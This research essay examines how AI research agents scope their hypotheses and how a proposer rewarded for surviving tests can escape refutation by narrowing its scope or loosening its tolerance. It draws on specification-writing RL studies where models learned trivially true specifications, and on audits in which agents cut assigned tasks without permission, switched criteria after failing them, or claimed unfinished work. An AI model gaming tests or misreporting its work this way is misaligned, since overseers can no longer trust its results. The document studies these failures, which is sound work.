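Two of the four flagged cases suggest that the procedure needs tightening. In episode 19, the muons' spread at 10 m was larger, as the agent had said, but by only 0.21 nanoseconds. A check of the direction alone would have passed the prediction even though the size was wrong, so the prediction needs a tolerance. In the case of the Gemini agent that blamed scattering, the reversal at 25 m was a fluctuation, and pooling many runs restored the order the agent had claimed. The claim was still too broad, because the spread fails at 10 m, but the check flagged it because of the fluctuation. Single runs of 50 events gave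 the reverse order in 5 of 26 cases at 25 m and in 10 of 25 at 10 m. One more simulation is therefore not enough, and an arbiter should ask for a larger sample before admitting such a test.

The study covers one simulated detector, with five episodes per prompt for Claude and one per prompt for each Gemini model, and Eulig alone classified the episodes. It shows that these mistakes happen, but Eulig does not claim to know how often. A much larger study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), suggests that weak testing is common, at least in older models. It analysed agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in eight scientific domains. In 53% of the reasoning records, an agent stated a hypothesis without designing any experiment to test it, and in 68% it gathered evidence and then ignored it. Claude Sonnet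 4.5 labelled the records, so the percentages depend partly on its judgement.

### Which tests these claims make fair

A claim about "all distances" can fairly be tested at any distance. The Gemini agent claimed that electrons have the wider spread everywhere, so a test at 20 m was fair even if the agent had only looked at 10 m. Taken literally, the claim also covers 40 m, although so few photons would probably arrive there that a test could not show much. If the agent had declared 10 m alone, the arbiter would have excluded the tests at 20 and 25 m. The claim would then have depended on a larger sample at 10 m, where the pooled data show almost no difference.

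An AI system can limit its claim honestly and still explain its result wrongly. The three Claude agents under prompt A saw their measure weaken with distance and limited their claims accordingly. An arbiter would be right to exclude a test of that measure at 25 m, and the measure does separate the particles at 10 m. If the declaration covered only the measure, a false explanation of why it works would therefore go untested.

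The remedy is to treat the mechanism as a separate claim with the same scope. If an agent writes that electrons have a sharper start at 10 m, a test designer can count the photons in the first nanosecond at 10 m. The claim fails that test, which is within the declared distance. Eulig thinks this kind of recalculation is possible only when somebody already knows a sound measure. That may be too pessimistic, since "sharper start" practically describes what to count. But the designer would still need to choose a short enough window. Four of the five Claude agents under prompt B tried only windows of 5 nanoseconds or more, found weak separation, and dropped the early fraction.

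### Limits that disappear in a summary

An AI system that proposes a hypothesis usually builds it on published findings, and it can drop the limits on those findings before it runs any test. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of research abstracts and articles from 10 language models. They looked for three kinds of broadening: dropping a quantity such as "many" or "75%", changing a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

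In one of the trials, the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

Peters and Chin-Yee found broad conclusions of these kinds in 20 of 100 medical abstracts, but in 93 of LLaMA 3.3's 100 summaries when they told it to avoid inaccuracies. Across the prompts they tried, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 added broad conclusions in 26–73% of cases, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. The researchers also compared summaries of 100 full articles by three of the models with expert summaries of the same articles from a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion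 were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary.

These figures measure wording, so changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" counts as broadening, though many readers would barely notice the difference. Peters and Chin-Yee also used the original text as their standard, without judging whether its conclusions were justified.

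Unqualified wording does affect readers, however, and it affects models more than people. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people and two models to rate how widely 18 research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale. Biomedical researchers rated unqualified conclusions about half a point lower than laypeople did, while ChatGPT-5 rated them about a quarter of a point higher than laypeople and DeepSeek-V3.1 about half a point higher. When asked how best to report a moderate effect from a single study, ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, and people chose it 6% of the time. If a model deciding which tests are in scope reads an unqualified hypothesis this broadly, it will probably admit tests that a specialist would exclude.

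Newer systems still overstate what their sources show. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, checked the main conclusions of research reports by seven systems against the documents each report cited. One recurring fault, which they call scope expansion, is stating a result from a particular setup without its conditions. A language model scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, with 3 or more meaning a material overstatement. Across the four sets of questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 25–27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the model had flagged in a sample.

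The systems overstate their findings partly because they open few of the sources they cite. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited and GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19%; for the rest, they relied on search results. Singha Roy and colleagues tried giving both systems the full documents, instructions to match claims to the evidence, or both. With both, the share of material overstatements fell from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5 and from 29% to 12% for Luna, a much larger drop than either change achieved alone. A proposer asked to declare a scope should therefore be given the full text of the underlying studies, since a search result may omit the conditions it needs.

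Efforts to correct overstatement can go too far. In *CalBrief*, Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) had people label 96 conclusions drawn from small sets of papers as having moderate or weak support. Under their guidelines, a conclusion about a single benchmark can have moderate support if the evidence bears directly on that benchmark. They also built a program that assigned labels by fixed rules. It matched the human label only 3% of the time, while calling every conclusion "moderate" would have matched 64%. Much of the shortfall arose because the program could also answer "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence", which the human labels did not include. But its rules also marked a conclusion as uncertain when nobody had validated it elsewhere, which faults a limited claim for lacking evidence about cases it does not cover.

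### Rewording a claim to fit its evidence

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes a method for reducing an overstated claim to what the evidence supports. Li splits a claim into four parts: the hypothesis, the strength of the assertion, the boundary within which it applies, and its status, such as "possible" or "demonstrated". Evidence "licenses" a claim if it provides at least as much support as the field requires for that kind of claim. Li calls a shortfall an "epistemic debt", which the author can remove by gathering more evidence or changing any of the four parts.

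A seven-level ladder shows what each kind of claim requires. At the lowest level, L0, a system has only proposed a possible mechanism, which must be plausible and consistent with the literature. L2 requires a controlled experiment, L3 independent replication, and L5 replication in several settings with explicit boundaries. The top level, L6, covers practical uses such as a drug and requires evidence of safety and efficacy.

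Li's worked example is Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several agents generate and criticise hypotheses. Saying that it discovered new treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia would overstate one of its results and would be a claim at L6. The evidence was that Co-Scientist had suggested existing drugs that might work against the disease, and that some of those selected for testing acted against leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Li rewords the claim to say that the system generated candidate drugs, and that selected ones showed anti-tumour activity in specific cell lines, with experts guiding the validation. Li also wants each claim paired with the stronger one that remains unsupported, which here is that the drugs are a clinically validated therapy.

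The same method would narrow the claim in episode 19 to something like "in simulations at 40 GeV, muons have a wider spread of arrival times than electrons at 20 and 25 m". This removes the claim about 10 m and the faulty explanation, and keeps a result the agent's data support.

Rewording a claim as "no claim beyond a proposal" is always safe, so Li requires the strongest version of the original claim that the evidence supports. Several versions may qualify, such as a firm claim about a few cell lines and a tentative one about many, and the author then has to choose between them. The proposal is conceptual, and Li did not test whether people or models applying it would agree on what a given body of evidence supports.

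It also suits conclusions better than hypotheses. If a proposer declared only what its evidence already established, the test designer would have nothing interesting to test. Li's four parts suggest a solution, since boundary and status are separate. A proposer can declare a wide scope and state that most of it is untested.

### Whether agents can place a boundary

These studies measure overstatement, but none of them rewards an agent for declaring the correct scope, and no published study of scientific hypotheses seems to have done so. The closest evidence comes from programming, where models sometimes write preconditions that are too permissive.

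Tests of research agents usually score the finding itself. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave groups of agents the research questions from three published papers and withheld the results. Their system recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. A finding counted as recovered if the agents' report stated something substantively similar and gave evidence for it, so a report that exaggerated how widely the finding applies could probably still earn credit.

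In Eulig's prompt C, five Claude agents were asked for the limitations of the early fraction, and all five correctly warned that it becomes unreliable at 25 m. This gives some reason for optimism, but the agents had been told which measure to use and gained nothing by setting the limit too near or too far.

Eulig suggests a benchmark in which a measure stops working at a known setting, with a score for whether the agent finds the boundary before anyone reveals it. The spread would be a suitable case, because it fails at 10 m and works at 20 m. An agent that declared the whole range from 10 to 25 m would be claiming too much. A score that counted only failed predictions would give full marks to an agent that declared only 20 m, even though that agent would have missed most of the range in which the measure works.

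## How a narrower scope helps a proposer escape tests

An agent that overstates the scope of its hypothesis exposes it to tests that the evidence gives no reason to expect it to pass. If a proposer is penalized when its hypothesis is defeated, its easiest response is to claim a narrower scope. Narrowing the scope never makes a hypothesis easier to defeat, and the proof takes two lines. Let S′ be part of the scope S, and keep the formula f and the tolerance ε the same.

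1. A test defeats the claim on S′ only if its case lies in S′ and the measured outcome differs from f(x) by more than ε.
2. Every case in S′ is also in S, so the same test defeats the claim on S.

Narrowing the scope never lowers a proposer's chance of surviving a fixed list of proposed tests. Suppose the test designer proposes 20 tests at random from all the cases of interest, and the formula fails in 10% of those cases. A proposer that declares every case in scope survives with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If it excludes most of the failing cases, so that only 2% of all cases are both in scope and failures, its chance rises to 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If the scope is empty, the arbiter excludes all 20 tests and the proposer is certain to survive.

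This requires a fixed list of tests. If the designer replaces each excluded test with a random one from inside the scope, a proposer that cuts away the part where its formula works will do worse. But the proposer chooses what to cut, so it can still benefit if it knows roughly where the formula is weak.

Suppose the proposer earns one point if its hypothesis survives and nothing otherwise. Its expected reward is then the hypothesis's chance of survival, so an empty scope earns the maximum with any formula. Narrow scopes earn more on average, so training makes them more frequent, even if the proposer doesn't intend to avoid tests. Banning empty scopes would barely help, because the proposer could declare a single case that it had already measured.

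A proposer that makes no claim outside its scope also can't be refuted for drawing the scope too small. A 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason illustrates this problem. He showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the hidden rule by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "even numbers increasing by two", when the rule was any increasing sequence. Triples such as 8, 10, 12 fit both rules, so testing them couldn't reveal the mistake.

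In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) gave 12 language models a version of the game with categories instead of numbers. If the hidden rule is "animals" and a model guesses "vertebrates", every trio of vertebrates it proposes will fit. Only a trio from outside its guess, such as three insects, can show that the rule is broader. For almost all the models, the current guess was narrower than the rule in more than half of the turns spent testing. The opening examples all come from a subcategory, which encourages narrow guesses, so this result measures a mistake in reasoning and not an attempt to escape tests. Players can still discover the mistake, because a guess about the whole rule is wrong if three insects also fit. But if a proposer declared vertebrates as its scope and said nothing about other animals, the arbiter would exclude the test with insects.

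### Five forms of narrowing

The simplest way to do this is to limit the scope to the cases already observed. Suppose a proposer has timed steel balls of 1 mm and 3 mm sinking in glycerine, at 2.5 and 22.7 mm/s, and draws a straight line through the two results. The line is wrong because speed grows with the square of the diameter, and at 2 mm it predicts 12.6 mm/s, which is 25% too fast. One test at 2 mm would refute the claim if the declared scope were "steel balls from 1 to 3 mm", but if the scope is "steel balls of 1 mm or 3 mm", the test designer can only repeat measurements the proposer has already made. A cautious proposer with no theory would also stay within the range it had checked, but it would normally include the sizes in between, where a test could show that the formula is wrong.

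A proposer can also narrow the scope by listing known failures as exceptions. Suppose it finds that Stokes's law works in ten liquids but not in ketchup or wet paint, and declares the scope to be "all liquids except ketchup and paint". It is right to exclude cases where it knows the law fails, but it would do better to exclude all liquids that get thinner or thicker when stirred. That scope accounts for both failures and identifies other liquids where the law should fail. Anyone can write a list of exceptions for any formula, however bad, without explaining the failures or predicting new ones.

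*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) gives an example of narrowing done well. It describes a system in which agents save rules for their own later use, each with a written scope. One rule, to edit an existing calendar event instead of creating a new one, applied to any request mentioning "reschedule". It helped, but it failed too many of the tests meant to falsify it. The system then limited the rule to requests to change an event's time when exactly one event matched. The falsification failures fell to zero, and the rule kept 73.1% of the improvement it had brought. An empty scope would also have eliminated the failures, so the retained improvement is better evidence that the narrowing was reasonable.

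Some conditions are impossible to create or check. Stokes derived his law for a sphere in a liquid without boundaries. If a proposer declared that condition, the arbiter would have to exclude every test, because every real liquid has a container or a surface. Physicists often use such idealisations honestly, but they can usually say how closely a test must match them. The declaration for Stokes's law does this by setting a limit on the container's width. If a proposer can't give such a figure, the condition only excludes tests. Conditions that are each easy to meet can also leave a narrow scope when combined. Ten independent conditions that each hold in 80% of cases all hold together in about 11%.

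Vague wording lets the proposer narrow its scope later. "Small balls in thick liquids" may be the best description it has at an early stage, but it can then dismiss any failed test by saying the ball was too big, while still counting every success. The arbiter removes most of this advantage by admitting tests when the declaration is unclear. Before any test, it could also ask the proposer and someone who has seen only the declaration to judge whether each of the same dozen sample cases is in scope. If their answers differ, the wording is too vague.

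Widening the tolerance has the same effect, even if the range stays the same. Any result that falls outside the larger tolerance also falls outside the smaller one, so the subset argument still applies. For the 2 mm steel ball in water, Stokes's law misses by 96% of the predicted speed. With a tolerance of 100%, the law would pass in water, even if the ball didn't sink at all. Someone who checked only which cases the declaration covered wouldn't notice the problem. A wide tolerance can also have an honest reason, such as poor instruments, so the arbiter should look for a list of known errors that roughly add up to the tolerance, as there is for the 10% in the Stokes's law declaration.

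### Telling narrowing from caution

A cautious proposer and an evasive one can submit the same declaration, so an arbiter can rarely be sure which kind of proposer it is dealing with. The most useful warning sign is a boundary with no stated reason. Another is a boundary set where the proposer's data end. For example, if the largest ball a proposer has timed in glycerine was 3 mm across, its data end at an Archimedes number of about 1.1. A declared limit of 1.1 probably reflects the end of the data rather than a change in the physics.

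That is acceptable if the proposer says so. It's more suspicious if the proposer gives a physical reason that doesn't fit. Suppose it says that inertia becomes too large above 1.1. Oseen's correction shows that inertia adds only about 1% to the drag there, well within a 10% tolerance. The arbiter can calculate this without running a test, but only because somebody has already worked out the theory. For a new hypothesis, it would often have to take the reason on trust.

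### Agents that cut down an assigned task

There is better evidence that AI agents reduce the work they are asked to do. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers and to set the conditions it would have to meet. Nine AI agents then attempted the resulting 15 open problems, with no time limit. None of the 135 submissions met every condition. One missing item was enough to fail, and the best agent, GPT-6-Astra, passed 84% of the items specific to each problem. But 114 submissions also failed an integrity check, for example because the paper didn't match its code or reported numbers that conflicted with the logs.

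In three of the problems, agents have to map where a theory or method stops working, which is the same skill needed to declare a scope. One task is to find where an approximate theory of crossing laser beams that exchange energy in a magnetised plasma stops agreeing with detailed particle simulations, and which of the theory's assumptions fails first. Another is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its answer becomes wrong. The third is to find conditions in which a simulator of quantum plasmas is valid and conditions in which it is fundamentally invalid.

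Lee and colleagues audited the records of 64 submissions. In 21 of them they found what they call self-directed scope reduction, in which an agent, without permission, replaces required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower objective. An AI agent drafted the labels, and three of the researchers checked each one. The following table counts their published labels by model.

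| Agent | Submissions audited | Reduced the task | Reduced it on the three boundary problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 1 | 0 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 5 | 2 of 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 4 | 2 of 2 |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download. They account for 12 of the 21 cases but only 17 of the 64 audits. On the boundary problems, all six of their audited submissions reduced the task, and none of the seven from other models did. The numbers are small, and the list does not include the two strongest agents, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

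On the laser problem, Kimi K3 ran simulations at a reduced scale and planned to check them against a published curve, accepting a difference of up to 0.35 in the gain, a measure of the energy transferred. With no magnetic field, the simulated gain was 0.256 and the published value was 1.106. The plan allowed one adjustment and then another check. Instead, the agent wrote "fallback: use trend + ordering only" and described this as a rule it had registered beforehand. A claim about order alone can be true however large the error is, as long as the order is unchanged, so switching to such a claim amounts to widening the tolerance after a miss.

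DeepSeek-V4-Pro did something similar on the noise problem, where it had to find the smallest number of repeated measurements that gave an accurate answer. In one configuration, the answer was off by about 1.29 with both 30,000 and a million measurements, which was outside the tolerance. The agent then reported 30,000 after switching its criterion from accuracy to a small spread between runs, which a wrong answer can meet if the runs agree closely.

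While working on the plasma simulator, GLM-5.3 set the scope of its claim to fit its data. A sign came out reversed at all three grid resolutions it tried, and it treated this as a fundamental limit of the simulator, although it wrote in its own notes that a finer grid would avoid the problem.

In several records, the stated reason for narrowing the scope was to save time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro estimated that 80 simulations for another problem would take 10.7 hours, wrote "I need to REDUCE the scope", and halved the number, although nobody had set a deadline.

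These are all cases of agents reducing an assigned task, which is related to narrowing the scope of a hypothesis but not the same. No test designer was trying to refute these agents' claims, and an agent that runs half the experiments and claims half as much has reported its result honestly, even if it hasn't done its job. In 68 of the 135 submissions, the agent made the opposite mistake and claimed work it had never completed. The Kimi and DeepSeek cases come closest to escaping a test, because both agents changed a criterion after seeing that their results failed it. Lee and colleagues also accept that cutting down a plan can be reasonable in research.

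### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured whether AI proposers declare narrower scopes when tests threaten their hypotheses, outside programming, where researchers have caught specification-writing models gaming their rewards. The nearest observation comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents had six days and $3,000 of model credit to answer the question behind an unpublished paper. When AI reviewers criticised draft after draft, the agents added caveats to their existing findings and carried on in the same unpromising directions. A caveat can be an honest correction, but both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent, so they could have afforded more experiments. The study covered two papers, with one repeated using a different model, which is too few to show how common the habit is.

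Logs of how hypotheses change could help reveal when one has been narrowed to escape tests. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) presents a protocol that records when an agent refines or merges its hypotheses and whether each one ends up supported, refuted or dormant. In its trials, an agent running on GPT-5.5 resolved every hypothesis, while one on GPT-5.4-mini left 36% open on average. These counts don't show whether a hypothesis survived because it was right or because refinement had left it claiming very little. To find out, someone would have to record how many cases each version covered.

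A fairly simple experiment could test whether rewarding a proposer for surviving the designer's tests leads it to narrow its scope. Researchers could give the proposer the same data twice, with and without the reward, and count how many cases on a fixed list each declaration covers. They would also need to compare the tolerances, because the count wouldn't change if the proposer kept its range but loosened its tolerance.

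## What trained models did when they wrote their own preconditions

Programming offers something close to that experiment. In formal verification, a program comes with a specification, a precise statement of what the program does, and a tool called a verifier tries to prove that the statement is true for every possible input. Researchers have trained language models to write specifications for existing programs and rewarded them when the proof succeeded. Such a model is in much the same position as a proposer rewarded when its hypothesis survives.

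Like a property-based test, a specification has a precondition on the input x. It also has a postcondition, which the output y must meet whenever x meets the precondition:

for every input x with output y, Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y)

The precondition again corresponds to a hypothesis's scope, and the postcondition to its prediction and tolerance. The program stands for nature, because it is fixed and the model has to describe it. The verifier stands for a test designer that can try every case in scope at once. If the precondition is "false", no input meets it, so the specification is true of any program. A postcondition of "true" has the same effect because every output meets it. The equivalents for a hypothesis are an empty scope and an unlimited tolerance.

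*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A method called Max returns the largest number in a list of natural numbers, or −1 if the list is empty. In the specification below, m is the number it returns.

```
requires  the list is not empty
ensures   m is at least as large as every number in the list
```

The verifier accepts this specification, but it has two faults. The precondition excludes the empty list, which Max can handle, and the postcondition would allow a program to return 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. Both faults matter in practice because when one method calls another, Dafny uses only the called method's specification, not its code. Dafny would therefore reject any call to Max on a list that might be empty.

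### Rewarding only the proof

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained language models of five sizes to add specifications to Dafny programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already written a reference specification for each program. The models first learned to imitate 3,000 examples, then trained on another 4,500 with reinforcement learning. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the result compiled and whether the verifier accepted it. The table shows how two of the models did on programs held back from training, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

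| Training | 3B: verified | 3B: at least as strong as the reference | 14B: verified | 14B: at least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 48.0% | 26.6% | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Plus reward for verification | 85.2% | 30.7% | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Plus rewards for verification and strength | 75.0% | 44.7% | 85.9% | 55.3% |

When rewarded only for verification, the models got much better at having specifications accepted but barely better at writing good ones. Among the 3B model's verified specifications, the share at least as strong as the reference fell from about 55% to 36%. Yan and colleagues report that quality kept falling during this training, yet the final figures are slightly above those for imitation alone. Both could be true if quality rose early and then declined.

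The models had learned to leave out clauses that the verifier couldn't prove and to write ones that were trivially true. One specification, for code that sets up a game board, included the guarantees that 500 ≤ 5000 and that "abc" equals "abc".

In a second example, a program searches a square grid for the letter "p" and returns its position. The reference requires the grid to contain a "p" and guarantees that there is one at the returned position. The model trained on verification alone dropped the requirement, which widened the scope. But it guaranteed only that each coordinate was at least −1 and smaller than the width of the grid, which corresponds to loosening the tolerance in a scoped hypothesis. A program that returned (−1, −1) every time would satisfy that guarantee, wherever the "p" was.

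To stop this, Yan and colleagues added a "subset reward", which a specification earns only if the verifier can prove two implications:

1. Pre_ref ⇒ Pre_model
2. Pre_ref ⇒ (Post_model ⇒ Post_ref)

The first implication requires the model's precondition to admit every input that the reference admits, so a precondition of "false", which admits no inputs, fails unless the reference also admits none. The second requires the model's postcondition to rule out every output that the reference rules out, for each input the reference admits. A proposer facing the same two conditions could not declare a smaller scope than the reference or allow itself a larger error within that scope.

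In the grid example, the model trained with this reward again dropped the requirement that the grid contain a "p". This time it guaranteed that if the program returned (−1, −1), the grid had no "p", and that if the program returned a position inside the grid, that position held a "p". Its scope was wider than the reference's, and it still made a useful claim about the extra cases.

The subset reward is only as good as the reference. If the reference for Max left out empty lists, a model could leave them out too without losing reward. The reward can also penalize sensible narrowing. In one failed case, the program handles weather data, and the reference requires every value, including humidity and pressure, to be at least −273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius. The model instead required humidity and pressure not to be negative. Yan and colleagues class this specification as too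 weak, but its precondition also breaks the first implication by being too strong, since it excludes a humidity of −200, as most people would.

Another of their examples contains a precondition that really is too narrow. The program divides 100 by a whole number x and drops any remainder. A trained model correctly required x to be non-zero, but it also required x to divide 100 exactly, which is unnecessary. This excludes 3, for which the program correctly returns 33, and leaves only 18 values of x. The verifier accepted the specification, and Yan and colleagues present it as a success because the model made a hidden assumption explicit. Comparing it with a reference that required only a non-zero x would have exposed the mistake. Nothing suggests the model added the condition to make the proof easier, since the proof works without it.

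### Taking points off for omitted cases

SpecRL scores specifications without comparing them to a reference. Its reward has four stages, and a specification must pass each one to reach the next:

- 0.05 if the model's output contains Dafny code
- 0.15 if the code compiles
- 0.30 if the verifier accepts the specification
- up to 0.50 for the share of negative tests that the specification rejects

A negative test pairs an input with an output that the program does not produce. To make one, a language model proposes an input, SpecRL runs the program to find the true output, and the model then suggests plausible wrong outputs. Some inputs are deliberately chosen to fall near or outside the boundary of the original specification's precondition.

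A negative test pairs an input x with a wrong output y, and a specification rejects it if Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y) is false. If the precondition is too narrow to include x, the implication is automatically true, so the specification accepts the wrong output and loses the point for that test.

Huang and colleagues compare the faulty specification of Max with a stronger one that has no precondition. The stronger one guarantees that m is at least as large as every number in the list and that, if the list is not empty, m is one of its numbers.

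| Input | True output | Wrong output | Faulty specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Share rejected | | | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Both specifications pass the first three stages, which are worth 0.50 together, so their total rewards are 0.625 and 0.875. The difference comes entirely from the guarantee that m is in the list. Dropping the precondition did not raise the reward by itself, because the stronger specification still guarantees nothing about an empty list. A model would have to add "if the list is empty, m is −1" to reject the last test and earn the full reward of 1. If it required a non-empty list, no postcondition could earn it more than 0.875.

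The condition "if the list is not empty" limits a claim equally whether it appears in the precondition or the postcondition. An arbiter who measured scope by preconditions alone would credit the stronger specification with covering empty lists, even though it permits any output for them. The proposer of a scientific hypothesis could likewise declare a wide scope and put the exceptions in the claim.

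SpecRL also gives no reward to a specification that contains "requires false" or "ensures true". Without this rule, an empty specification would earn 0.50 for passing the first three stages, while a serious attempt that compiled but could not be proved would earn 0.20. The rule against "requires false" was a precaution, and Huang and colleagues do not report a run in which a model wrote it.

The trained models were tested on 232 programs derived from contest problems. The table shows results for the largest model (7B), which had eight attempts per program. The middle row is for a version that keeps SpecRL's first three stages but replaces the negative tests with an all-or-nothing comparison to a reference, similar to Re:Form's.

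| Training | Verified | Negative tests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| Comparison with a reference | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| Negative tests (SpecRL) | 16.8% | 27.0% |

In their summary, Huang and colleagues report relative improvements over imitation alone of about 50% in verification and 26% in rejected tests. In absolute terms, each improvement is less than six percentage points, and the model still failed to produce a verified specification for five out of six programs.

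Negative tests did better than the reference comparison partly because they keep rewarding improvements after a specification has surpassed the reference. For example, one program searches a list for a name. Its reference specification guarantees that any match the program reports is real, but allows the program to miss matches. The model trained by comparison with the reference added a guarantee that the program would find a match at the start of the list. That specification beat the reference and earned full credit, but it rejected only five of the eight negative tests. SpecRL's model extended the guarantee to the whole list, and its specification rejected all eight.

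Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the reward and retrained a smaller model (1.5B parameters). With the full reward, 4.4% of single attempts were verified, and the specifications rejected 22.2% of negative tests. Without the negative tests, the share rejected fell to 19.1%. Without the reward for verification, it rose to 29.4%, but fewer specifications were verified than after imitation alone (1.7%). That model had learned to write claims that ruled out a lot but that the verifier could not prove. A proposer rewarded only for how much its hypothesis ruled out would probably overclaim in the same way.

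These results do not show how much of SpecRL's gain came from wider preconditions, because Huang and colleagues do not separate the negative tests that fall outside a precondition from those that expose a weak postcondition. The examples they discuss in detail mostly involve postconditions.

### Out-of-scope cases and coverage

The faulty specification of Max makes no claim about the empty list, so that case cannot refute it. The case can still lower the specification's score. An arbiter could likewise exclude a case as a test of whether a scientific hypothesis is true but still count it when measuring the hypothesis's coverage.

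In the earlier example, the proposer drew a straight line through the sinking speeds of two steel balls in glycerine and declared its scope to be "steel balls of 1 mm or 3 mm". The arbiter has to exclude a test at 2 mm, but it can check whether the hypothesis rules out an absurd result there, such as a speed of 100 mm/s. The hypothesis doesn't, so it loses coverage. If the proposer declares all sizes from 1 to 3 mm, the hypothesis does rule out 100 mm/s, but a real measurement at 2 mm will refute it. The proposer has to accept either lower coverage or refutation unless it finds a better formula.

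An arbiter can also catch a tolerance that is too wide by asking whether the claim rules out absurd results. A tolerance of 100% would let Stokes's law pass in water, for example, but the claim would no longer rule out a motionless ball.

### Preconditions that admit too much

Models that weren't rewarded for getting a proof accepted tended to make the opposite mistake. In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models descriptions of 189 programming tasks and asked them to write specifications in Lean. One task is to remove the item at position k from a list. Counting from zero, k has to be less than the length of the list. A model would wrongly exclude the last item if it required k to be less than the length minus one, and would admit a position with nothing to remove if it allowed k to equal the length.

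All ten models wrote preconditions that were too permissive more often than ones that were too narrow. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 10.7% were too permissive and 0.6% too narrow. The gap was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.0 (3.3% against 1.7%), though the evaluation could not classify another 5–7% of that model's preconditions. The instructions to write preconditions "as permissive as possible" probably explain part of the pattern.

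Some preconditions were still too narrow, often by a single case. In a task to find the k most common numbers in a list, k may be as large as the number of different values. One model required k to be smaller, which excluded the list containing only the number 5 with k = 1.

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency in newer models. They gave six AI agents 581 problems from Codeforces and had them write specifications for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. To test whether a precondition was too broad, they used inputs that contestants had submitted as hacks and the site had rejected as illegal. On average, every agent did worse at rejecting illegal inputs than at accepting legal ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex handled 91.0% of the legal inputs correctly and 82.6% of the illegal ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, the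 figures were 92.6% and 90.9%.

The setup may also have encouraged this. The agents could check their work on three sample tests per problem. All of these were valid cases, so they could reveal a precondition that was too narrow but not one that was too broad. Similarly, a proposer that has seen only cases where its formula works can't tell from its data where the formula stops working.

The mistakes often involved a guarantee about the input as a whole. One problem supplies a list of rectangles and guarantees that all of them, except perhaps one, share a common point. The preconditions from GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each rectangle's coordinates separately but omitted this guarantee, without which there may be no correct answer. In another problem, the program has to choose four sticks that form a rectangle. Kimi K2.6's precondition allowed lists that contain no such four sticks.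 Even a correct program would fail a proper postcondition on such inputs, just as Stokes's law would fail a test with a steel ball in water if its proposer declared that it covers all liquids.

An agent could also understand a problem and still get its specification wrong. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct program for 153 of the 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. When they asked the model to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 faulty ones. A proposer may similarly have the right formula and the wrong scope, and an arbiter running on the same model could miss the error.

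### Where the parallel breaks down

Running a program on almost any input costs little and gives a definite output. Huang and colleagues built more than 58,000 negative tests for about $250. A laboratory experiment may take weeks, and its result has measurement error, so nobody can be sure that an outcome close to the true one is wrong. An arbiter could still use absurd outcomes, but these would not distinguish a good hypothesis from a slightly loose one.

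A new hypothesis also has no reference specification, so an arbiter could not apply the first implication of the subset reward to it. A test designer can try only a limited number of cases, whereas a verifier can prove that a specification holds for every input.

Even for a program, the right scope is not always every input the code can handle. Max may return −1 for an empty list only to prevent a crash, and its programmer may never have meant anyone to rely on that result. SpecRL measures how closely a specification matches the code, whatever the programmer intended, so it would penalise a programmer who deliberately left empty lists out of the specification. A reward for covering every possible case would penalise a cautious scientist in the same way.

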